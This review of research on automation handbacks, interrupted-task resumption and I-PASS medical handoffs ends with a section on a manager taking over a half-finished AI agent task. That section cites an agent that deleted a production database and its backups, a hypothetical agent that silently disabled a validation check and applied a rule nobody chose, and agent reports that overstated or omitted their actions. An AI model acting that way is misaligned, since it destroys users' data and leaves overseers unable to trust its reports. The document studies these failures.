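Most of the automation discussed so far does a fixed share of a task until it stops. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, defines adaptive automation as automation whose degree changes in real time, in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload. For example, a cockpit computer might take over fuel management when hostile aircraft appear and return it once they have gone. This is meant to help people when they are overloaded and keep them involved the rest of the time, but a pilot may have to take the same task back many times in one flight.

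An automation cycle is one stretch of automated control followed by one stretch of manual control. With shorter cycles, the person has to take back control more often but has less time to lose track of the task before each handback.

### A trigger that sets itself off

The computer needs a way to decide when to help. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) lists four possible triggers: an event such as a new target on the radar, a drop in the pilot's performance, a physiological sign of strain, or a model's prediction that the pilot is about to struggle. Each has drawbacks. A pilot may be coping well when the new target appears. Measured performance drops only after the pilot needs help, and there is little performance to measure when the pilot is mostly monitoring. Physiological signals are available continuously. Prinzel (1998) assessed brain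 activity as a basis for allocating tasks in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*.

Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, pointed out that automation triggered by high workload can also retrigger itself. The computer takes a task, the pilot's workload falls, and the computer gives the task back. Taking it back is itself work, which may be enough to trigger the automation again. Control could then oscillate between pilot and computer even if nothing outside the cockpit changed.

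An invented example shows how a computer can keep taking back a task the pilot could handle. Suppose workload runs from 0 to 100, and the computer takes over tracking when workload is above 60 and returns it when workload is below 60. Tracking by hand adds 15 points, and taking it back adds another 10 for the first few seconds. If the pilot's other tasks add up to 40, tracking by hand would bring workload to a steady 55. But while the computer is tracking, workload is 40, so it returns the task. Workload jumps to 65, and the computer takes the task again before workload can settle at 55.

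Separate thresholds for taking and returning a task can stop control from changing hands repeatedly, just as a thermostat avoids constant switching by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the workload of the task plus the extra effort of taking it back, which together come to 25 points here. If the computer takes the tracking when workload is above 60 and returns it only below 30, the pilot's workload peaks at no more than 55 after a return, and the pilot keeps the task. If the computer returned it below 40 instead, a pilot at 39 would jump to 64, and the computer would take the task again.

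A wide gap between the thresholds prevents oscillation, but it also keeps the task automated for longer, which gives the pilot more time to lose track of what is happening. With a lower threshold of 30, for example, the computer keeps the tracking task even though the pilot with 40 points of other work could do it by hand.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used separate upper and lower thresholds in a US Army flight-task simulation. Their computer estimated workload from the active subtasks, using scores calculated in advance for 192 combinations. An estimate like this probably misses the extra effort of taking a task back. That makes oscillation less likely, but only because the estimate leaves out some of the workload when the pilot may be struggling most.

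Scallen and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a minimum time during which a task cannot change hands. With a one-minute minimum, the extra effort of taking back the tracking would pass before the computer could step in again, and the pilot in the example would settle at 55 even with a single threshold. But if the pilot's other tasks added up to 50, tracking by hand would keep workload at 65, and control would still pass back and forth about once a minute. A minimum time can also delay help when workload really rises. The two remedies can be combined, since a minimum time also guards against a noisy workload signal that briefly crosses both thresholds.

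### Ten-minute turns

Parasuraman and colleagues tested 24 young adults who were not pilots to find out whether frequent changes do any harm. Each participant did three tasks at once on a computer: keeping a drifting symbol centred with a joystick, resetting gauges that went out of range, and switching pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. In each half-hour session, participants did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had the computer do one of them for the next ten, and then did all three by hand again. They did four sessions over two days.

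Four groups of six people took part. The computer took over a different task in each of three groups. The fourth group had no automation and did an unrelated reaction-time task during the middle ten minutes.

People generally did better at their other two tasks while the computer did the third, although the benefit was reliable only in the first session. The return to manual control had no measurable cost. These are the averages before and after the middle ten minutes:

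| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 135.4 | 127.9 |
| Time to respond to a gauge | 3.79 seconds | 3.47 seconds |
| Gauge faults caught | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Fuel error | 464 | 443 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and three of the four were improvements.

A brief drop in performance could easily have gone unnoticed, however. If someone's tracking error doubled for 30 seconds after the return, their ten-minute average would rise by only 5 per cent. The averages also cover all the groups, so only a quarter of the people in the tracking figure had just taken back tracking. The others had taken back a different task or none. If error doubled for those 30 seconds in that quarter alone, the overall average would rise by little more than 1 per cent.

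Practice makes the comparison even harder. The manual stretch after automation always came later in the session than the one before it, and people were still improving. The group without automation could have helped to separate the effect of practice from the effect of returning to manual control, but Parasuraman and colleagues decided that they didn't need the comparison because they had found no impairment. The experiment makes a large impairment lasting most of ten minutes unlikely, but it gives little evidence about the first half-minute, when the drivers in Merat's 2014 experiment had trouble.

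The US Navy nevertheless drew a general guideline from this work. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of the Navy's research, states that relatively short cycles do not harm manual skills. "Short" here meant about ten minutes.

Other experiments in the collection found that a planned return to manual control can help people catch the automation's failures once it resumes. In one, 18 people who were not pilots did tracking and fuel management by hand while an unreliable computer monitored the gauges. During the first 40 minutes, they caught about 35 per cent of the faults that the computer missed. Some of them then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the computer resumed, they caught about 60 per cent of the faults it missed, roughly twice the rate of those who had not taken over the gauges. Experienced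 pilots benefited similarly.

The improvement faded as the automation continued, but in a further experiment a second period of manual control helped to maintain it. A designer who considers only the effort each handback takes would therefore schedule too few. A planned handback at a quiet moment requires some effort, but the person may then be more likely to notice when the automation fails without warning.

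### Turns of less than a minute

Scallen and colleagues wanted to test much shorter cycles. They noted that pilots in the Gulf War often spent less than 30 seconds over a target and left other tasks to automation while concentrating on releasing weapons. Ten-minute experiments are of little use for understanding a system that takes and returns a task that quickly.

The six pilots averaged about 3,700 flying hours. They managed fuel and monitored gauges by hand throughout, while the tracking task alternated between computer and pilot in equal stretches of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Each pilot did nine five-minute runs, one for each combination of stretch length and three levels of tracking difficulty. In about a tenth of the automated stretches, the automation failed and the pilot got the tracking back early.

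Tracking error was larger with longer cycles, and the difference between 15-second and 60-second turns was statistically significant. If each return to manual control had added the same amount of error, the shortest cycles should have produced the worst tracking, since a run with 15-second turns had ten complete cycles and a run with 60-second turns had only two. Cycle length had no significant effect on the other two tasks.

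Scallen and colleagues then looked only at the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, and the difference between cycle lengths disappeared. The extra error in the 60-second turns must therefore have come in the remaining 45 seconds.

That is hard to explain as an effect of switching to manual control, which should be largest just after the switch and then shrink. The pilots may have been able to concentrate fully for 15 seconds but not for 60. They may also have turned back to the fuel and gauges once the tracking seemed under control. Or the computer may have left the cursor close to the target, so that large errors took time to build up. All three explanations concern the length of the manual stretch, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the length of the automated stretch because the two were always equal.

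Scallen and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that "excessively short cycles of automation prove disruptive to performance". But their tracking data showed an advantage for the shortest cycle, which they call counter-intuitive in their discussion. The best support for the warning comes from the pilots' reports. They rated the shortest cycles as more demanding on their time and mental effort, though neither difference quite reached significance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.08). In a questionnaire, pilots called the switching moderately distracting, and three of the five who answered in full said they could not track at their best immediately after control returned to them.

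The experiment does not show that rapid switching made performance worse. The warning could still be right about cycles shorter than 15 seconds, or about long flights, because a pilot who tracks well in a five-minute run by working harder might not keep that up for an hour.

It can't show that switching was harmless, either, because no pilot tracked by hand throughout. If every return to manual control added the same amount of error to its first 15 seconds, that analysis would find no difference between cycle lengths. To measure this added error, the experimenters would have had to compare those 15 seconds with the same moments in an uninterrupted manual run.

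### Separating timing from the amount of automation

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied cycle time along with the level of automation. People did a control task while also monitoring a gauge. A computer helped with the control task at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and people did it by hand for the rest. Other conditions were entirely manual or fully automated. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation that appears to report the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

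The level of automation mattered most for situation awareness and performance on the control task. Performance was best at a low level, while awareness was higher at intermediate levels. Cycle time mattered most for how hard people felt they were working and how well they monitored the gauge. When the computer helped more of the time, people had more attention to spare and monitored better. Kaber and Endsley suggest that cycles longer than those studied before may be better for overall performance.

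This experiment does not show that fewer handbacks are better. Cycle time meant the share of the task that people did with automation, so a longer cycle also gave them more help. To test the effect of switching, a researcher would keep the total automated time the same and divide it into more or fewer stretches.

Timing also matters, because a change of control may be easier at a quiet moment than at a busy one. Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues tried to isolate this effect in an experiment in Morrison's collection. In two 20-minute sessions, each participant chose when to give the tracking to the computer. In two others, the computer replayed the schedule another participant had chosen. A replayed session therefore had the same number of changes at the same times as the original, but they no longer suited the needs of the person at the controls. An on-screen message warned participants shortly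 before each replayed change, so that it was not a complete surprise.

A preliminary analysis found that automation made overall performance slightly worse in both kinds of session, but less so when people had chosen the times themselves. The schedules were the same, so the number of changes can't explain the difference. People may have chosen good times, or a brief warning may not have prepared them as fully as starting the change themselves.

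However, the participants did not choose when to take the tracking back. Once they started the automation, it ran for exactly two minutes and then returned the task. The experiment therefore shows a benefit from choosing when to hand a task to automation. Choosing the start may also help with the return, because a person can pick two minutes that are likely to end at a convenient time, but the analysis did not test that separately.

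Performance was also worse on all three measures with more switches, and Hilburn and colleagues took this as a sign that very frequent cycling might be harmful. But people chose how often to switch in half of the sessions, and those who were struggling may have asked for help more often. The replayed sessions would give a fairer test, since nobody in them chose the number of switches, but in all the sessions each extra use of the automation also added two minutes of automated time.

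### How long to wait before a return

The experiments don't show whether there is a best length of time to leave a task automated. That depends on how much harder the task becomes to take back as that time increases, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that a return after L minutes of automation costs the person some extra minutes of work:

- cost of one return = c + aL²

Here c is the fixed cost of changing over, such as putting down other work and finding the controls. The term aL² is the cost of catching up, which grows faster and faster with time away. Dividing by L gives the cost per automated minute:

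- cost per automated minute = c/L + aL

As L increases, c/L falls because each return covers more automated time, while aL rises because each return is harder. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at L = √(c/a). If c is 2 and a is 0.005, the best interval is √400, or 20 minutes.

| Minutes of automation before each return | Fixed cost per minute | Catching-up cost per minute | Total |
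|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 80 | 0.025 | 0.400 | 0.425 |

Returning the task every 5 minutes creates as much extra work per minute as returning it every 80. At 5 minutes, the person often repeats the fixed work that every return requires, while at 80 minutes each return takes 34 minutes of extra work, mostly catching up. The total changes slowly near the best interval of 20 minutes, so a designer who chose 10 or 40 minutes would add only a quarter to the extra work per minute.

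A best interval exists only because catching up gets disproportionately harder the longer someone is away. If the cost of catching up grew in proportion to time away, a return would cost c + bL, and the cost per automated minute would be c/L + b, which keeps falling as L grows. A longer interval would then always be better. This would also be true if the cost levelled off, for instance because someone who has been away for an hour has already lost track of everything.

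The evidence does not show which of these curves is right. In the first 15 seconds after taking back control, Scallen's pilots tracked about equally well whether the automation had run for 15, 30 or 60 seconds, which suggests that catching up affects performance little after such short periods. Over longer periods, the effect might grow quickly in a task where things keep changing, such as managing traffic, and slowly in one where little changes. To find the curve, researchers would have to return a task after, say, 1, 5, 20 and 60 minutes of automation, keep the manual stretches equal, and compare each return with uninterrupted manual work.

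Even a well-measured curve would not be enough to choose the interval, because the one with the lowest average catch-up time may still produce some very bad returns to manual control. Thirty-four minutes of catching up may be acceptable for a report due next week, but a low average over the preceding 80 minutes does not help a pilot who has seconds to respond. The calculation also leaves out the benefit that Navy researchers found from occasional periods of manual control, which would favour shorter intervals.

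### Choosing, expecting and easing into a return

Vogl and colleagues studied who should decide when a task changes hands. Twenty-four Army aviators tracked a target, answered radio calls, managed fuel and responded to warning lights. In the forced condition, the computer took over and returned these subtasks without the aviator's approval. In the voluntary condition, it suggested each change by turning a switch red or green, and the aviator decided whether to make it. The aviators completed both conditions with and without a panel that displayed their estimated workload and the thresholds for switching.

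Aviators understood the situation better when changes of control were voluntary than when they were forced. When the experimenters froze the simulation and asked questions, average comprehension scores for voluntary changes were 0.85 out of 1 without the panel and 0.82 with it, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 for forced changes. Aviators also did much better at the radio task with voluntary changes. However, their perception scores, which covered details such as which lights were on, were lower, and the method of changing control made no significant difference to workload overall.

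One of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round. People who make a change themselves are likely to remember it, so part of their advantage may come from remembering their own actions rather than from understanding the flight better. The scores also cover ten-minute runs that include changes in both directions, so they do not show how well aviators did just after taking a task back.

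Choice may also have altered how much automation the aviators used and when. Someone who could give the radio to the computer whenever it helped most would probably get a better radio score, even if changing over was no easier. Replaying the schedule each aviator chose to another aviator, as Hilburn's group did, would separate the effect of the schedule from that of easier changeovers.

Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary changes as the default and forced ones for emergencies. That is reasonable, but it relies on people noticing when they need help. In a study also in Morrison's collection, Harris, Hancock and Arthur let people hand tracking to the computer whenever they wanted. Participants used the automation for an average of 280 seconds in one period and 168 seconds in a later one, when they were more tired, although individuals differed so much that the drop is uncertain. Their average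 error in managing fuel more than doubled between the two periods. In the first period, people who were managing fuel badly used the automation more often, but in the later one they used it infrequently. A system that leaves every change to the person may therefore give the least help to people too tired to ask for it.

People can also be ready for a change they did not choose if they can see it coming. The workload panel could have helped, because it showed how close the computer was to taking or returning a task. Vogl and colleagues advise against displaying such a panel all the time, reporting that it raised workload and made aviators worse at predicting what would happen next. But their table of averages gives prediction scores of 0.72 and 0.54 with the panel and only 0.21 and 0.36 without it. By their own scoring, average multitasking efficiency was also better with the panel. The text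 and the table can't both be right, so this evidence does not justify removing such displays.

Most of the returns in these experiments were fairly predictable. Parasuraman's participants got their task back every ten minutes, and Hilburn's had a two-minute limit. By contrast, the pilots of Air France 447 got control back without warning because of a fault that they also had to diagnose. The small effects measured in the laboratory may therefore depend on people knowing roughly when a task will return. Scallen's experiment included both predictable and unexpected returns, because the automation sometimes failed early. Comparing them would have shown how surprise affected the same pilots, although the result would have been uncertain with only six pilots and few failures.

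A warning gives people time to look around before they take over, but control may still return all at once. In a gradual transfer, the computer would reduce its control over several seconds or minutes. A car might slowly weaken its steering assistance, or a plant computer might return one valve at a time. A gradual transfer should help people most with regaining the feel of the controls, because they can practise while the machine still limits their mistakes. It should help less if they don't know what the traffic is doing, unless it also gives them more time to find out.

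Gradual transfer could also leave people unsure which part of the task is theirs. A driver who turns the wheel while the car is still steering feels the combined effect and may learn a response that is wrong once the car stops steering. Gluckman and colleagues, in Morrison's collection, studied a steadier kind of sharing, in which the computer handled some gauge faults and the person handled the rest. People had to notice a fault and also work out who should respond to it. According to the collection's review of this research, sharing the gauge task increased workload.

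The same researchers expected sharing to work better for managing fuel, where the right action depends on earlier events and a person who keeps some of the work can stay up to date. By that reasoning, a gradual return would suit tasks that depend on earlier events more than those made up of separate, simple responses.

The Army experiment did not compare gradual and immediate transfers, because both its forced and its voluntary changes moved a whole subtask at once. A fair test would give people the same time between the first warning and full control in both cases. Otherwise, a driver whose car phases out automated steering over five seconds would also get five more seconds to look at the road, and any improvement might come from the extra time alone.

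## Resuming interrupted work and taking over from a colleague

Unlike a driver who takes back the wheel in moving traffic, someone who takes over a half-finished report or program can read for an hour before changing anything, because the work stays as the last person left it. The hard part is working out what that person intended and how much of it they had done, which may be harder to see than a slow vehicle on the road.

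The closest research is on interruptions. Its main measure is resumption lag, the time from the end of an interruption to the first action on the interrupted task. In most of these experiments, nobody works on the task during the interruption, so people only have to remember their own place in it.

### How an intention fades

Theories of problem solving have often assumed that the mind keeps its goals in a stack, like plates, with the newest on top and the older ones safe underneath. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue instead that a goal is an ordinary memory. If someone sets it aside, it fades, and newer goals compete with it. The goal with the highest activation directs what the person does next, and they calculate activation like this:

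- activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here n is the number of times the goal has come to mind, and T is the number of seconds since the person formed it. Altmann and Trafton assume that someone concentrating on a goal can bring it to mind about ten times a second, so one second of concentration gives an activation of ln(10), or 2.3. If the goal doesn't come to mind again, its activation is 1.6 at 4 seconds, 0.9 at 16 and 0.2 at 64. Activation falls as much between 1 and 4 seconds as it does between 16 and 64.

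When a person returns to an interrupted task, newer goals are more active than the old one, so the old one needs a cue to revive it. The cue works only if the person connected it with the goal before the interruption and notices it again afterwards. A cursor left in a half-written formula can be such a cue. A note that a colleague sticks on the screen during lunch may contain useful information, but it can't revive the goal in this way because the person hadn't seen it before the interruption.

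The last few seconds before an interruption can therefore make it easier to resume. While the phone rings, a person can finish a step or notice something that will still be there after the call. Altmann and Trafton predicted this benefit from their model, which they had tested on solution times and errors in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and later experiments supported the prediction. People who had eight seconds' warning of an interruption resumed faster than people who had none, although those without warning improved with practice. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, describe another experiment in which people resumed more slowly if the mouse cursor had moved from the last button they clicked to a corner of the screen.

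The model could also explain why people leave the original in the photocopier. Wanting the copies reminds a person of the remaining steps, but that reminder is gone once they have the copies. Tidying-up steps at the end of any job may be easy to forget for the same reason.

### Returning after a few seconds or a minute

*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested how quickly this fading affects people. Twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder, which took many small steps that each student usually did in the same order. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and the student had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. When the recorder came back, students took 1.55 seconds on average to click, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks without an interruption. Each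 extra second of interruption added about 0.03 seconds.

The 0.6-second difference is not the total time lost. Between interruptions, the students clicked about every half-second, much faster than in the uninterrupted trials. They may have been hurrying, or may have planned several clicks ahead while following the aeroplane.

A second experiment used interruptions of up to 58 seconds. This formula fitted the averages closely:

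- resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(length of interruption in seconds)

It reports a lag of 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 seconds after a 13-second one and 1.80 seconds after a 58-second one. The share of students' first clicks that were for the wrong step also rose, from 2 per cent after the shortest interruptions to 10 per cent after the two longest.

Monk and colleagues conclude that the lag begins to level off once an interruption lasts roughly 15 to 25 seconds. They found no significant difference between interruptions of 38 and 58 seconds, but the formula predicts a difference of only 0.08 seconds, which would be hard to detect with the 11 students they analysed. They also warn against drawing conclusions about interruptions longer than a minute. If the formula did hold for an hour-long interruption, the lag would still be only 2.6 seconds, so forgetting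 just the next step is probably not why people need minutes to get back into complicated work.

The difficulty of catching up therefore rose at a slowing rate, and a curve of that shape would not produce a best interval between handbacks. But unlike traffic or a chemical process, the video recorder didn't change while the students were away.

The third experiment varied what 36 students did during the interruption. One group saw a blank screen, one followed the aeroplane, and one listened to letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet.

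| During the interruption | Average resumption lag | Added per second of interruption | Wrong first clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 seconds | 0.011 seconds | 2% |
| Following the aeroplane | 1.61 seconds | 0.013 seconds | 1% |
| Comparing letters | 1.79 seconds | 0.039 seconds | 6% |

Students comparing letters could hardly think about the recorder, so they forgot their place in the task fastest. Even those with nothing to do resumed more slowly after longer interruptions. The aeroplane result is puzzling because the same task added about 0.03 seconds per second of interruption in the earlier experiments. This time the interruptions came at regular five-second intervals, which may have helped students prepare.

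Results from other experiments conflict on how much the length of an interruption matters. Hodgetts and Jones found that people took longer to return to a puzzle after longer or more complex interruptions. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people took 3.65 seconds to resume after long interruptions and 2.00 after short ones. But *Opportune moments for task interruptions* reports no effect of length. The delay depended instead on where in the task the interruption came, and was 0.64 seconds at the worst point and 0.49 at the best. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, which used a task that kept changing, also found no effect of length by itself.

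All these figures cover only the period up to the first action. Monk, in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, found that interruptions keep affecting people's work after that action. Drivers similarly steer badly for a while after taking the wheel.

### What programmers do when they come back

To resume work on a program, a person may have to remember how several files fit together and why they were changing them. Parnin and Rugaber studied this using nearly 10,000 working sessions from 85 programmers, recorded by their code editors. A new session began whenever a programmer returned after at least 15 minutes of inactivity. Because the first click is weak evidence that someone is working again, they measured "edit lag", the time until the first change to the code.

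Programmers made their first change within a minute in only 10 per cent of the sessions that included any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30 per cent.

For 12 of the programmers, all at one company, the recordings also showed where they went in the code. In 1,213 sessions:

- They started editing without looking at any other part of the code in 7.5 per cent.
- They went back to the block of code they had last edited, sometimes after looking elsewhere, in 17 per cent.
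- They made their first change somewhere else in the other 83 per cent.

When programmers continued in the same block of code, they started within a minute 35 per cent of the time. That fell to 16 per cent when they looked around first, typically visiting about seven places. Parnin and Rugaber suggest that programmers may like to stop after finishing a step, so their last edit reminds them what comes next but isn't where they need to work.

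The recordings of the other 73 programmers covered other sources of information, including lists of tasks and lists of errors in the code. The programmers opened each kind of list in about 9 per cent of sessions, either before or after their first edit. In those sessions, they usually took more than half an hour to begin editing. They may have been planning new work or hunting for a bug, which takes time even without an interruption.

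Parnin and Rugaber treat their times as upper bounds on how long it takes to resume work. They couldn't tell whether a programmer was returning to an old task or starting a new one, and they had no comparison with how long the same people pause to read code mid-session. But nearly a third of the sessions longer than a minute contained no edits, so the times leave out people who came back, looked around and changed nothing. In a workplace study that Parnin and Rugaber cite, people did not resume 40 per cent of interrupted tasks.

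Better reminders seem to help a lot. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. The researchers then compared notes alone with two kinds of automatic record of a programmer's activity. Programmers with either record completed their interrupted tasks at twice the rate of those who had only notes. They preferred the record that showed pieces of code in the order they had worked on them.

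The record may have revived memories, as Altmann and Trafton would predict, or it may simply have supplied facts missing from the notes. Giving the same record to a programmer who had never seen the task would help separate these explanations. If the newcomer benefited just as much, the record would be useful mainly for its information.

### Taking over someone else's patients

A doctor starting a night shift is a newcomer to the work. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, night doctors have more patients than day doctors, don't know most of them, and have less supervision. They can't recall the day's work because they weren't there for it, and part of a patient's plan may be known only to a colleague who is about to go home.

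Amy Starmer and her team developed I-PASS to make sure that the colleague passes it on. The letters stand for the parts of a handoff, shown here for an invented patient, a child with asthma:

- **Illness severity.** She is stable.
- **Patient summary.** She came in yesterday after an asthma attack and is improving, with treatment every three hours.
- **Action list.** The night doctor needs to check her breathing at midnight.
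- **Situation awareness and contingency plans.** If she needs treatment more often than every two hours, the night doctor should call a senior doctor.
- **Synthesis by receiver.** The night doctor repeats the main points back.

The middle items on this list cover the outgoing doctor's intentions, which the night doctor could not work out from the child's test results. If there is nothing to do or no complication to expect, the outgoing doctor should say so, because otherwise the night doctor can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the outgoing doctor forgot to mention it.

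When the incoming doctor repeats the plan back, the outgoing doctor can catch a misunderstanding before leaving. Repeating the plan may also make the incoming doctor think about it. The incoming doctor can also ask questions in a conversation, which may not be possible with a note from an absent colleague or an AI agent.

### Whether structured handoffs reduce errors

Starmer's group introduced I-PASS for trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compares the six months before each hospital's six-month introduction period with the six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions in total.

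| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm from care | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent, while the small change in unpreventable harm was not statistically significant. Doctors passed on more of the information they were supposed to, but spoken handoffs took about the same time, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before.

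The study had no comparison hospitals without the programme, so something else that changed over the same period could have reduced errors. To guard against this, the researchers compared the same months of the year and started the programme at different times in different hospitals. The rate of unpreventable harm also stayed steady, which makes it less likely that staff had begun to record fewer problems of every kind.

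Other details give reason for caution. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started. Two doctors who didn't know then judged each incident, but they initially agreed on only 70 per cent of the classifications. Errors in taking patients' histories or examining patients fell from 43 to none. A drop that complete may partly reflect changes in how people classified errors, as well as better handoffs.

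Errors at one hospital also fell unusually far, from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would be about 17 per cent. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction, although their handoffs improved too. Because the programme included workshops, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, it's impossible to tell from the results how much any one part, such as repeating the plan back, contributed.

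The study compares ordinary handoffs with better ones, so it does not measure the full harm of changing doctors. Measuring that would require comparing patients who changed doctors with similar patients who kept the same one. Even that comparison would be difficult, because a doctor who stays all night knows the patients but gets tired, which is partly why hospitals accept more handoffs.

A later study tried I-PASS in 32 hospitals, including adult wards and community hospitals. Reported harm related to handoffs fell by nearly half, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2022) reports that receivers gave a good spoken summary of what they had heard in 83 per cent of handoffs, up from 31 per cent. These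 results suggest the method works outside children's wards. But the larger fall in harm isn't directly comparable with the 2014 result, which counted preventable harm of all kinds. Training people to care about handoffs could also change which events they report.

Better handoffs have not always led to measurably better results for patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handoffs and found that eight of nine measures of quality were still better after 18 months. It found no significant change in readmissions or urinary infections. Both depend on much besides the handoff, so a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

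## What the findings predict when an AI agent returns a half-finished task

An office manager asks an AI agent to move 2,000 customer records from the company's old software to a new system, then goes to a meeting. Each old record has a contact email and a billing email, but the new system has room for only one address. The agent moves 1,400 records, reaches one in which the two addresses differ, and stops. When the manager comes back, the agent has left a message saying how many records it moved and asking which address to keep.

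This example is invented, but the situation is ordinary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

The manager can answer with one click, but a good answer requires knowing more about the work than the message contains. Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026), in *Omo*, distinguish between finding a piece of agent work again and recovering its context, which means working out the goal, what has changed and what to do next. Here the window is still open, so the manager only has to recover the context.

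### What the manager has to find out

The figure of 1,400 may not mean that 1,400 customers are in the new system. If the new system rejected 12 records and the agent copied 12 others twice after a timeout, the total is still 1,400. To find the missing customers, the manager has to check each customer's number in both systems, not just compare totals. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who found that one of 15 files had not changed, although the agent had reported updating it.

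The record that stopped the agent is probably not the first with two different addresses. Suppose the agent handled 70 earlier ones by keeping the address with the more recent date, and stopped at this one only because neither address has a date. The manager never chose the date rule and may not know that it exists. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call this delegating discretion (the judgement about how to do a task) as well as actions. If the company needs the address that receives invoices, some of the 70 records are wrong.

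If the manager spot-checked 20 of the 1,400 records at random, there would be about a 36 per cent chance of missing all 70. Listing every record whose two addresses differ in the old software would find them all, but the manager would think to do that only if they already suspected a problem with earlier conflicts.

The agent may also have written part of the next record, such as the customer's name but no email or order history. The customer may appear twice if the manager starts again from that record, but the record stays incomplete if they skip it. When an agent stops, its software can abandon the current step, finish it or undo it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that the success of a takeover depends partly on how the system handles the interrupted step.

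Before stopping, the agent may have tried to put both addresses in one field, which the new system rejected, and then to add a second field, which it lacked permission to do. Without knowing this, the manager may spend half an hour trying the same things. A failed attempt can also leave unwanted changes in the new system. If the agent switched off the check for valid email addresses and never switched it back on, the manager will get no warning about later typing mistakes.

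### How this differs from a driver's handback

*Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) quotes a driver who said a semi-autonomous car would hand back control on a country road if it could not see around a sharp bend. The car keeps approaching the bend whether or not the driver is ready. When an AI agent returns a task with 600 records left, the records stay where they are, so the manager can read for an hour before changing anything.

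Waiting can cause problems, though. If customers keep changing their details in the old software, the 1,400 copies go out of date, and if the new system sends invoices at midnight, the manager has a deadline. An agent can also do damage before anyone can step in. In one of the 695 reported incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues say that whether people can undo an action depends on what it left intact. The manager can probably undo the move if the agent only copied the records, but perhaps not if it deleted each original after copying it.

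An agent usually leaves a log of its actions, which a driver taking back the wheel doesn't get. But the user may read only the agent's own summary, and in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the summary referred to about one action in eleven. *Task-State Governance* (2026) warns that users who have only the agent's report can't verify what changed. The log helps the manager only if they can read it or have software that compares the two systems.

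The manager can also ask the agent how it settled the earlier conflicts, but the answer may contain the same mistakes as the summary, since the same model writes both. A list of the 70 records with both addresses is safer, because the manager can check it against the old software.

The manager doesn't have to finish the job either. They can choose a rule and tell the agent to carry on, or give the work to another agent. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a new agent can start exactly where another stopped, with the same browser tabs open and instructions for only the remaining work. The system's rules forbid this if the first agent left things in a corrupt state, so someone still has to judge whether the 1,400 records are sound. Even an accurate record of progress may not prevent duplicates. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), two agents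 repeated an address update that their notes already listed as complete.

In other ways, the manager is worse off than the driver. Drivers know how to drive and can see much of what they need through the windscreen. The manager may never have looked at the records, and so would have no earlier understanding of the work to update.

The person taking over may also lack the skill to finish. Hapuarachchi and Edwards give the example of a teacher building a worksheet tool, who isn't used to looking for answers in a terminal or a list of code changes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who rely on agents while learning a task may never develop the skills to take it over. If the manager can't write a script, copying the last 600 records by hand at three minutes each would take 30 hours.

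### Findings that don't carry over

Driving takeover times, measured in seconds, aren't useful for predicting how long the manager will need, because the manager doesn't have to reach for a wheel. The 20 seconds that viewers needed to judge other cars' speeds also don't predict how long it takes to understand a database.

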